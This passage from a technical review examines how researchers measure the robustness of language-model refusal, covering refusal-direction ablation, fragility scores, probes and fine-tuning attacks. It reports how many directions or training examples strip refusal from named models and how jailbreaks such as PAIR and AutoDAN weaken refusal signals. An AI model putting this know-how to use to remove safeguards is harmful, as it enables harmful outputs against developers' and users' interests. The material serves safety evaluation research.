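$$(\mu^{\text{aligned}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{aligned}}_{\text{harmless}}) - (\mu^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmless}}),$$

and the first bracket is the refusal direction before scaling. The match is therefore close unless the base model already separates the two kinds of prompt along some other direction. For example, if the aligned difference is (3, 4, 0) and the base difference is (3, 0, 0), the result is (0, 4, 0), and its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.8. The high cosines show that the correction removes the common shift. They are not independent evidence that refusal occupies one direction, and Qwen's 0.50 may say more about its base model than about how its refusal works.

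### Does a low rank mean that refusal is easy to remove?

To test whether the directions affect behavior, Nakamura deleted the top $k$ directions of the template-controlled matrix from the aligned models, in layers 45% to 70% of the way up. Nakamura then gave the models 100 harmful prompts that were not used to find the directions. The refusal rates below come from searching the responses for 15 stock phrases.

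| Directions deleted | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

In Gemma, deleting one direction made refusal collapse, and deleting three cut it from 0.99 to 0.00. In Llama, deleting three directions left refusal at 0.80.

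Effective rank puts these models in the wrong order of fragility. Breaking Gemma required removing one direction, Qwen about ten and Llama about twenty. Yet Llama has the lowest template-controlled rank, followed by Qwen and then Gemma, and a lower rank is usually taken to mean that a model is easier to break. Three models are too few to establish that the relationship is reversed, but they are enough to show that rank alone is a poor guide to how many directions an attacker must remove.

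The order of the directions by singular value is also an unreliable guide to their importance for refusal. In Llama, deleting only the first direction lowered refusal to 0.84, while deleting only the second left it at 0.99, slightly above the unedited model. Deleting the third, fourth or fifth alone gave 0.94. Refusal was also higher after deleting five directions (0.92) than after deleting three (0.80). A direction can account for much of what training changed but have little effect on refusal. Nakamura therefore recommends measuring refusal at several values of $k$ in each model family, instead of inferring importance from the singular values.

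The deletions behind these curves may damage more than safety, because the top direction of the template-controlled matrix isn't the refusal direction and probably carries general effects of post-training. Random directions are a limited control for this, because they usually carry less of the activation. Nakamura reports no test of general ability after the deletions, and a search for refusal phrases would count garbled text as a non-refusal. A language model judge checked 150 Llama answers. The paper reports 100% agreement between the judge and the phrase search, but it also describes seven answers that contained a refusal phrase and that the judge classified as compliance. Nakamura didn't run the same check on Gemma or Qwen, where deleting three directions had larger effects.

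Nakamura ran a more direct test on a small artificial network, using training to control how concentrated the safety behavior was. The network has three layers, 128 hidden units and 20 inputs. It learns a simple yes-or-no task and a safety rule that the answer must be 0 whenever the first three inputs all exceed 1. Adding the rule through a single direction gave an effective rank of 0.008 of the width, or one direction out of 128. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.17. Fine-tuning with an extra term that rewards high rank gave 0.33 to 0.40, depending on the term's strength.

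So effective rank tracks the concentration that training introduced, but it doesn't track robustness in the same way. The network had an effective rank of about 0.40 at both strength 5 and strength 50. After the top 40 directions were removed, the strength-5 version still obeyed the safety rule on all relevant inputs, while the strength-50 version obeyed it on only 10%. With 80 directions removed, the figures were 100% and 14%. A developer could therefore raise a model's rank without making its safety harder to remove.

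The robust version may be less impressive than it looks. The safe answer is always 0, so a network that answered 0 to everything would score perfectly. At strength 5, obedience was 86% before any deletion and rose to 100% afterward, as it would if the damaged network answered 0 every time. Nakamura's conclusion that equal ranks can accompany very different behavior holds either way.

### The Geometric Fragility Score

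Nakamura's protocol describes how safety training changed a model but makes no prediction about fine-tuning. The Geometric Fragility Score, also from 2026, is meant to predict, before any fine-tuning, which models will start helping with harmful requests after training on harmless data.

The score begins with contrastive PCA. Ordinary PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and these may reflect topic or length. Contrastive PCA looks for directions that vary a lot in one set of activations and little in another, here the aligned model's and the base model's. In its usual form, it picks the unit vector $v$ that maximizes

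$$v^{\top}(C_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{base}})\,v,$$

where each $C$ is a covariance matrix and $\alpha$ sets how heavily variation in the base model counts against a direction. Suppose the aligned model's variance is 10 along one axis and 6 along another, while the base model's is 9 and 1. Ordinary PCA picks the first axis. With $\alpha = 1$, the contrastive scores are 1 and 5, so contrastive PCA picks the second.

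Two numbers then describe the chosen direction at each layer $\ell$. The separation $d_\ell$ is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless prompt along the direction, in standard deviations. The overlap $c_\ell$ is the absolute cosine between the direction and the refusal direction. For a model with $L$ layers,

$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,(1 - c_\ell).$$

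A high score is meant to indicate fragility. A model scores high when it separates harmful from harmless prompts strongly, in late layers, and along a direction far from the refusal direction. The developers suggest that refusal close to the usual refusal direction may be harder for a small fine-tuning update to erase, though they call this an interpretation, not a proof. The explanation could apply only to fine-tuning, because refusal that lies along the refusal direction is the easiest kind to remove by deleting that direction.

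The evidence comes from overlapping sets of models, 21 in total, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These models generally separate harmful from harmless prompts along a few directions. Picking the best layer and direction after seeing the data inflates the measured separation ($d$), so in 14 models the developers found the direction with half the prompts and measured $d$ on the other half. It fell by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations. In the four models studied most closely, $d$ on the held-out half was between 2.71 and 3.23. But base models can also separate these prompts, so a large $d$ doesn't show that safety training created the separation.

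The developers also compared which prompts lie close together inside each of those four models. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical arrangements. The values ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, far above those for shuffled prompts. The models arrange prompts in similar ways, though the layer with the strongest separation differs between them.

Do the directions control refusal? The developers deleted several from each of six models and measured refusal on 100 harmful prompts.

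| Model | Nothing deleted | First PCA direction | First contrastive PCA direction | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
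| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In four of the six models, at least one deletion lowered refusal by more than sampling error would explain. But deleting the contrastive PCA direction, which the score uses, did so only in Mistral-7B-v0.2. Deleting Llama's fourth PCA direction raised refusal from 0.14 to 0.32. The score is therefore based largely on directions that have not been shown to affect refusal.

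Surprisingly, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused 14% of harmful prompts here and 97% in Nakamura's experiment. The prompts and scoring differ, and the developers' main ranking uses prompts without a chat template. Omitting the template keeps the formatting the same for base and aligned models, but few people would use an aligned model that way.

### The fine-tuning result behind the score

The predictive claim rests on seven models that the developers fine-tuned with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless examples. The table gives the share of 50 held-out harmful requests that each model then complied with.

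| Model | Before | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50 to 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
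| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five of the seven models were safe to begin with, complying with at most 10% of the requests. Of those five, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score and the lowest harmful compliance after 200 examples. The compliance gap at that point held across three random seeds, with Gemma's rate ranging from 0.48 to 0.80 while the other three core models reached 1.00 every time.

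The developers describe Gemma as retaining refusal, but that is hard to accept because it complied with every harmful request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples. It partially recovered at 200. The most robust model would have been Qwen-2.5-3B with a cutoff of 10 examples and Tulu with a cutoff of 25. The largest difference between initially safe models came at 5 examples, where Tulu complied with 80% of requests and the other four with at most 4%, so a useful forecast would have identified Tulu as the most fragile at that point.

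Even at 200 examples, one of the five models stood out, and a score unrelated to fine-tuning would have had a one-in-five chance of picking it. The developers limit their claim to the initially safe models in this set and ask for validation on a larger group. They are similarly cautious about the pattern that the four models trained only with direct preference optimization scored highest.

### The number of layers raises the score

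The formula has a further problem, which a calculation by hand brings out. Suppose that the separation is 3 and the cosine 0.5 at every layer. Each layer contributes $1.5\,\ell/L$, and since the fractions $\ell/L$ add up to $(L+1)/2$,

$$\text{GFS} = 1.5 \times \frac{L+1}{2}.$$

A model with 32 layers scores 1.5 × 16.5 = 24.75, and one with 48 layers scores 1.5 × 24.5 = 36.75. The second looks almost 50% more fragile, although every layer in both models has the same separation and overlap. Dividing the score by $(L+1)/2$ would fix this.

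The developers attribute Gemma's low score to overlap with the refusal direction, which averages 0.33 in Gemma and 0.26 in Qwen-2.5-7B, but depth also casts doubt on this explanation. Gemma has 42 layers and Qwen has 28. With a separation of 3 in every layer and those average overlaps, Gemma would score 3 × 0.67 × 21.5 = 43.2, and Qwen only 3 × 0.74 × 14.5 = 32.2. This estimate is rough because the real separation varies by layer, but overlap alone can't explain why Gemma scores lower. Either Gemma's separation is weak in many layers, or the published scores include some rescaling that the formula leaves out.

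The reported score for Starling-LM-7B-alpha is another sign of rescaling. The model has 32 layers and scores 0.18 when measured with its chat template. With the formula as written, $|d_\ell|(1-c_\ell)$ would have to average about 0.01, which is close to no separation. The scores of other models may well be comparable with one another, but readers can't check this from the formula.

The overlap term also depends heavily on the measurement method. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the average cosine between the first contrastive direction and the refusal direction is 0.10 on prompts without a template. With the template, and with the top five contrastive directions taken together at the layer of strongest separation, it is 0.99. In five of eight models measured this second way, the refusal direction lay within 20 degrees of the space spanned by those five directions. Whether a model's safety lies on or off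 the refusal direction may thus depend on the prompt format and the number of directions counted.

### Measuring the weights instead

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so some researchers look for warning signs there. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) proposed the VISAGE score, which adds random changes of varying size to the weights and averages how much safety remains. Four models with similar attack success rates had different VISAGE scores, so the score measures something that testing the unmodified model does not. But random changes may be a poor stand-in for fine-tuning, which moves the weights in particular directions.

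*LoX* (2025) applied the idea of effective rank to weights. It kept only the $k$ largest components of the difference between aligned and base weights, and found the smallest $k$ at which the attack success rate was still zero. Three components were enough for most models, but a Llama model aligned on 65,600 examples needed six. An advantage of this definition is that it counts the components needed for the behavior, whereas Nakamura's counts those that explain most of the change. Robustness to fine-tuning also rose with the amount of alignment data, but this doesn't show that a higher rank protects a model, because the data changed as well as the rank.

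The most developed theory comes from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tries to explain why training on harmless data damages safety. A random change in billions of weights should almost entirely miss the small set of directions that safety is sensitive to. In the paper's account, training starts out perpendicular to those directions but bends toward them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Under the paper's assumptions, the drift into sensitive directions grows at least as fast as $t^2$ early in training, where $t$ is training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. Doubling a short training run would multiply this minimum loss by 16.

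Their Overlap Score measures how far a weight change $\Delta W$ reaches into the sensitive directions:

$$\text{OS} = \Delta w^{\top} F\, \Delta w.$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the weight change, flattened into a vector and compressed by a random projection. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities on safe answers are to a change in each direction. If $F$ gave one direction a sensitivity of 100 and another a sensitivity of 1, a change of 0.5 along the first would score 25, and a change of 1 along the second would score 1.

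Springer and colleagues tested the score on two small models and seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, it mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, the separation wasn't clear. The team presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires $\Delta W$, which exists only after fine-tuning. It can replace a safety test after training. The score also compares datasets for a given model, so it can't show whether one model is more fragile than another.

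*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) also measured models after fine-tuning. It studied three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and found that the distance activations moved was a poor measure of the damage. WildGuard's activations moved least, yet its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% as its average activations for harmful and harmless inputs moved closer together. Granite Guardian, fine-tuned with a method meant to protect safety, moved farther but kept its arrangement of inputs and a refusal rate of 75%. These results suggest that the separation between harmful and harmless inputs describes damage better than distance moved does, but they don't show that separation measured before fine-tuning predicts the damage.

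### What a fair test of prediction would need

An internal score can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without predicting which attacks will succeed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined scores that separated the two well but, among the harmful prompts, tended to indicate less danger for successful jailbreaks than for failed ones. Researchers should test a fragility score against the outcome it is meant to forecast, and fix its formula, prompts and choice of layers before they see any fine-tuning results.

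The outcome measure should use the whole fine-tuning curve, such as the number of training examples at which a model first complies with half of the harmful requests. Gemma's recovery at 200 examples shows how much the result can depend on a single cutoff. The requests also need to be hard enough, and the training gentle enough, that the models don't all reach 100% compliance together.

Comparing training recipes also requires several copies of each model, trained with different random seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models on 25 mixtures of pretraining data, varying the random seeds of pretraining and of safety training. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These figures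 are for jailbreaks, but if fine-tuning is similar, comparing one Gemma with one Llama can't show whether a difference is due to the recipes or to chance.

A geometric score should also predict fragility better than easily obtained facts such as the model's initial refusal rate, size, family and number of layers. Comparing it with the number of layers is essential if the score is a sum over layers. The score should also work when safety training, model size, fine-tuning data or learning rate is varied separately. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) set the same standard for measures that predict how well a network will do on new data. It tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Some did well on average, but each one predicted the wrong direction of change every time under at least one kind of intervention.

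The number of models needed depends on the test. If only one model resists and the test is whether the score identifies it, at least 20 models are needed to reduce the probability of a correct guess to 5%. Testing whether the score ranks models by how much fine-tuning each can withstand gives stronger evidence from the same number of models. With five models and no ties, a score unrelated to the outcome would have a 1 in 120 chance of producing the correct order.

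## What does a probe's accuracy at each layer show?

A fragility score describes a whole model with one number, but researchers also study depth one layer at a time, using probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The network may use it much later or not at all, so if a probe's accuracy first becomes high at layer 10, that doesn't show that safety begins there.

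### Training a probe at every layer

The experimenter runs the model on labeled harmful and harmless prompts and records the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. For each activation $x$, a linear probe computes

$$s = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ until these estimates fit the labels, while the network itself stays the same. The experimenter tests the probe on prompts left out of training, then fits a new one at the next layer.

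Accuracy is the share of prompts whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold, normally $s = 0$. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and −1. Every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is 1. Accuracy is 0.75, because the harmless prompt that scores 0.5 is on the wrong side of the threshold.

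A probe's AUROC is often high well before the final layer. Lee and colleagues measured 0.958 at layer 9, 0.972 at layer 14 and 0.965 at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), a study of models that skip layers to save computation, reports 0.946 at layer 16.

Some papers equate the depth at which a model separates harmful from harmless prompts with the depth of its safety. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026), a different paper from the one by Wollschläger and colleagues, reports that Llama-3.1 processes the two kinds of prompt identically through 95% of its layers, while Qwen-2.5 separates them at about 40% depth. It describes Llama's pattern as a vulnerability and Qwen's as a defense. But Lee and colleagues' probe can tell the prompts apart less than a third of the way up Llama-3.1-8B, so the measured depth of separation depends heavily on the detection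 method.

Even an agreed depth wouldn't show which layers produce refusal. In the earlier hypothetical 40-layer model, each layer adds 1 unit when the request is harmful, and the model refuses only if the total exceeds 20. If the layers add nothing when the request is harmless, the totals after layer 1 are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so a probe separates them perfectly there and at every later layer. But refusal takes contributions from at least 21 layers, so it would be badly wrong to conclude from the probe's accuracy that only layer 1 matters for safety.

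### Harmful requests and decisions to refuse

What a probe detects depends on its labels. Experimenters train a harmfulness probe on requests labeled as harmful or harmless, and a decision probe on only harmful requests, labeled by whether the model refused them. A model can represent harmfulness and refusal differently. *HARC* (2026) computes a direction for each and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

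In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of probe to study damage from harmless training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Afterward, the smaller model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger one fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. The harmfulness probe's accuracy stayed at about 0.98 in both models. The decision probe did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it.

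That conclusion is too strong, because both models still declined about three-quarters or more of the requests. The probe result shows only that activations at the end of the prompt no longer predicted which requests the models would refuse. The models may have made that decision at a later token, such as while reasoning, where a probe on the prompt can't detect it. After fine-tuning, the smaller model wrote out its reasoning before 46% of its answers, and 41.7% of those answers were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the rest.

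Decision probes also face class imbalance, because aligned models refuse most harmful requests. Qwen2.5-14B refused 279 of the 300 requests in this study, so always predicting "refuse" scores 0.93. The best probe scored 0.95, a difference of six correct answers. It could have reached that score by classifying every refusal correctly but only 6 of the 21 requests that the model fulfilled.

Balanced accuracy shows the weakness by averaging the accuracy on each class. A probe that always guesses "refuse" is right on 100% of the refusals and 0% of the other cases, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A probe that is right on all the refusals and 6 of the 21 other cases scores (1 + 6/21)/2, or 0.64.

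Small differences from the baseline can also make encoding appear to start at the wrong layer. In the 3B model, Zhu and colleagues place the start of "decision encoding" at layer 18, where accuracy first exceeds the baseline (0.923 against 0.917). On 300 prompts, that is a difference of about two prompts, and sampling error alone would typically move such a score by about five.

### What safety training changes

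A model could refuse more after safety training because it recognizes harm better, or because it responds differently to harm it already recognized. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of base and aligned models (1 to 27 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained harmfulness probes on what each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream, and measured how much each addition pushes the model toward refusing.

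For this second measurement, they pass the residual stream $h$ at an intermediate point straight to the model's output stage. This gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v(h)$, called a logit. The refusal evidence score compares a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $C$ typical of compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

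This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' total probabilities. The refusal writing score of a block is the change in this quantity when the block adds its output:

$$\mathrm{RWS} = \mathrm{RES}(h_{\text{after}}) - \mathrm{RES}(h_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and compliance tokens 0.2 before an MLP block acts. The evidence score is log 3, or 1.10. If the block changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the score rises to log 8, or 2.08. The block's writing score is the increase, 0.98. A block might push every answer toward refusal, so Weng and colleagues subtract its average writing score on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. If the harmless average were 0.08 and the harmful average 0.98, the difference would be 0.90.

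Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and safety training did not consistently make it easier to detect. The amount that MLP blocks wrote toward refusal tokens, summed over layers, rose in all 18 pairs of base and aligned models, while the amount that attention blocks wrote rose in 12. The MLP change was also fairly specific to refusal. Weng and colleagues compared MLP writing toward refusal tokens with MLP writing toward 16 matched sets of unrelated tokens, and the ratio rose from 1.10 in base models to 4.20 in aligned ones.

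The positive MLP writing also seemed to shift toward later layers in aligned models. The final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23.01% of it in base models, close to the 25% an even spread would give, and 63.86% in aligned models. But only the aligned models received a chat template, the same mismatch that inflated effective rank in Nakamura's experiments. Weng and colleagues therefore gave both models in each of six pairs the same plain text and measured at the same token.

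| Pair | Total MLP refusal writing, base → aligned | Share from final quarter, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25.4% → 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72.5% → 79.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 32.7% → 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 49.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21.3% → 60.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20.3% → 15.3% |

Total refusal writing rose in all six pairs, which is good evidence that safety training strengthens it. The share in late layers rose in only two pairs, and the evidence that safety training moves the writing there holds mainly for models used with their normal chat format.

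The writing score can also miss a layer's contribution to refusal, because it measures only what the output stage can already turn into refusal words. An early layer could add a signal that later layers convert into "I cannot" and still score near zero.

An intervention by Weng and colleagues suggests that this happens. They took attention outputs from runs on harmful prompts and inserted them into runs on matched harmless prompts, which raised Gemma-4-12B's refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also restored the original outputs of selected later MLP blocks, refusals fell to 16, so the attention outputs had affected refusal largely through those blocks. The route was much less clear in Qwen3.5-9B, where restoring the later MLP outputs removed only 11% to 19% of the shift in the evidence score.

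Measuring harm recognition and refusal writing separately can also help explain why a jailbreak worked. In the three models examined, both signals were weak under ReNeLLM, which disguises a harmful request inside another task. Under PAIR and AutoDAN, which search for effective wordings, the harmfulness signal was stronger but refusal writing was still weak, a difference that an attack success rate would not show.

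### Harm stays readable after refusal is gone

Lee and colleagues tested whether a harmfulness probe still works after an attacker has removed refusal. They trained probes at four depths in each of six aligned models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples, which brought refusal close to zero, and applied the original probes unchanged. With three training seeds per model, this gave 72 cases.

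AUROC remained between 0.750 and 0.995, but accuracy at the old threshold was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 cases. The probes still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores as a whole had shifted past the threshold.

This can happen in the 40-layer model. Before the attack, the final total is 40 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, so a probe might put its threshold halfway, at 20. Retraining the last layer, as before, lowers the total on harmful requests to 14 and ends refusal. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, so AUROC is still 1. But 14 is below the threshold, so the probe now classifies every request as harmless, and its accuracy is 0.5 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

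Real models may lose refusal in a more complicated way. Probe accuracy fell further where scores had shifted more, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But putting the original model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B restored little refusal, so the damage was more than a shift along that direction.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the probe using only harmless prompts, by setting a new threshold that 95% of them scored below. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, with separate prompts for training, setting the threshold and testing, the new threshold raised average balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713. A recalibrated probe may therefore be useful as an external monitor, but recalibrating it does not make the model refuse.

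Most of a probe's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts comes from pretraining, not safety training. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models and their aligned versions, using exactly the same tokens for both. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned ones. The aligned version scored higher at every depth, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. Weng and colleagues found no systematic gain from alignment, perhaps because they probed the outputs of separate blocks instead of the whole residual stream.

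Some of this accuracy may not require a language model. A bag-of-words classifier, which sees how often words occur but not their order, reached 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts. The same kind of classifier reached 0.992 when separating harmful requests in AdvBench from ordinary instructions in Alpaca, a common pairing in this literature. Zhu and colleagues also took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, so much of their harmfulness probe's 0.98 may come from the topic of the prompt.

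The frozen-probe AUROCs may be somewhat high because Lee and colleagues tested each probe on its own training prompts, as encoded by the damaged model. In the stricter Llama test, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word counts, so in some cases the probe detected little beyond what word counts could.

### One later layer can change the answer

Li and Harris show more directly that a model can give a harmful answer even when a probe detects harm in the prompt from the model's activations. Their probes succeeded by layer 16, but 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored on the harmful side at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

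The next experiment tested the effect of skipping a single later layer while the model processed the prompt. In one case, the layer-16 probe strongly identified a request for a fake news report about a government disaster as harmful. The model refused the request when layer 21 ran, but wrote the report when that layer was skipped.

Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. The reversals show that computation after layer 16 can determine whether the model refuses, but the unchanged refusals suggest that most refusals do not depend on any one of the layers tested.

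The effect was larger in a test on FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skips some of its top 16 layers for individual tokens. On one set of jailbreak prompts, it answered harmfully 50.0% of the time. Forcing it to run layer 18 for every prompt token cut this to 21.9%, as did forcing layer 20 instead. Forcing layer 23 cut it only to 46.9%, and forcing layer 32 had no effect. A probe accuracy curve that was already high by layer 16 would not predict these differences.

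### A base model's probe works in its successors

If pretraining makes harm detectable by a probe, a probe trained on a base model might also work on models later trained from it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had been trained further into an instruction-tuned chat model and, separately, into a distilled model that learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

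The training prompts came from XSTest, where harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words. For example, the harmful counterpart of "How can I kill a Python process?" is about killing a person. Tsatsos always left a type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart out of training, so that the probe couldn't succeed by learning those words. AUROC on the base models was 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the successors, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

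Over the same training, the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35°. A large rotation can have a small effect on AUROC because of how the two are related. If the probe's scores for both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages lie $d'$ spreads apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

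where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest case, a rotation of 30° multiplies the separation by cos 30°, or 0.87. A separation of 2 becomes 1.73, and AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. The distilled models did better than this simple account predicts, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so did not affect its scores.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". A measured change in a model's safety direction is therefore weak evidence that training has damaged its safety, unless it is compared with changes in other directions.

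The probes did worse on new prompts from OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. Probes on the base models had an AUROC of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests, so they partly detect how harmful a request sounds. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

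### Which controls make a probe informative?

Experimenters need to compare a harmfulness probe with a text-only classifier on the same prompts, and preferably on a second prompt set from another source. To learn what safety training added, they also need to probe the base model, using identical tokens and the same measurement position. Weng and colleagues also shuffled the labels as a check, which should lower AUROC to about 0.5. If AUROC stays higher, a flaw in the procedure is raising the probe's score.

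With these controls, a probe can support a claim such as "harmfulness is linearly readable at layer 9, beyond what the words reveal, and was readable before safety training". But it can't measure how firmly refusal is embedded, because its AUROC is high in a base model, in the aligned model trained from it, and often in that aligned model after an attacker has removed refusal. To find out which layers refusal depends on, experimenters have to intervene, as Lee and colleagues did by patching activations and freezing layers.

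Decision probes are closer to the property of interest, but they need enough requests that the model refuses and enough that it answers. Plain harmful requests rarely provide both for a well-aligned model. Borderline requests and jailbreaks could, but they bring back the wording problem. If the model refuses plain requests and answers disguised ones, a probe can score well by detecting the disguise. Tsatsos's method of leaving out whole types of prompt would also help, if each type includes both refused and answered requests.

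## How much fine-tuning does it take to remove safety behavior?

The direct way to measure how easily refusal can be trained away is to fine-tune the model to remove it and record how much training that takes. Probing can't measure this because it doesn't change the model. Researchers usually report the number of training steps or examples, and a larger number suggests that safety is more firmly built in. The number also depends on the attacker's data, the learning rate and how much harm counts as removal, so two careful experimenters who choose these differently can rank the same models in opposite orders.

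### Counting steps, examples and compute

Fine-tuning proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the weights so that the example answers become more probable, and makes a small change. The learning rate sets the size of the change. Suppose an experimenter fixes the data, learning rate, batch size and so on, and calls the whole recipe attack $a$. If $\mathrm{ASR}_a(n)$ is the attack success rate after $n$ steps, the cost of removal at a threshold $\tau$ is

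$$N_\tau(a) = \min\{\,n : \mathrm{ASR}_a(n) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

If attack success is 0.1 after 10 fine-tuning steps, 0.4 after 20 and 0.7 after 50, the recorded number of steps to reach a threshold of 0.5 is 50. Attack success could have first reached 0.5 at any step from 21 to 50, because nobody tested the model in between.

The same attack can look quite different in size depending on whether it is measured in steps, examples or compute. One attack in the *LoX* experiments trains on 10 examples for ten passes in batches of 5, which makes 20 steps. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of harmless fine-tuning, trains on 1,000 examples in batches of 4 and reports its main results at step 300, just after one pass through the data. That is 100 times as many examples as in the *LoX* attack but only 15 times as many steps. Compute also depends on the size of the model. With equally long text,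 100 steps take roughly eight times as much compute on an 8-billion-parameter model as on a 1-billion-parameter model.

The best unit for measuring fine-tuning depends on what the attacker lacks. The number of examples matters most if harmful examples are hard to get, and compute matters most if the model is very large. Training steps are easy to count, but the same number of steps can represent different amounts of fine-tuning, because a step at a high learning rate moves the weights further.

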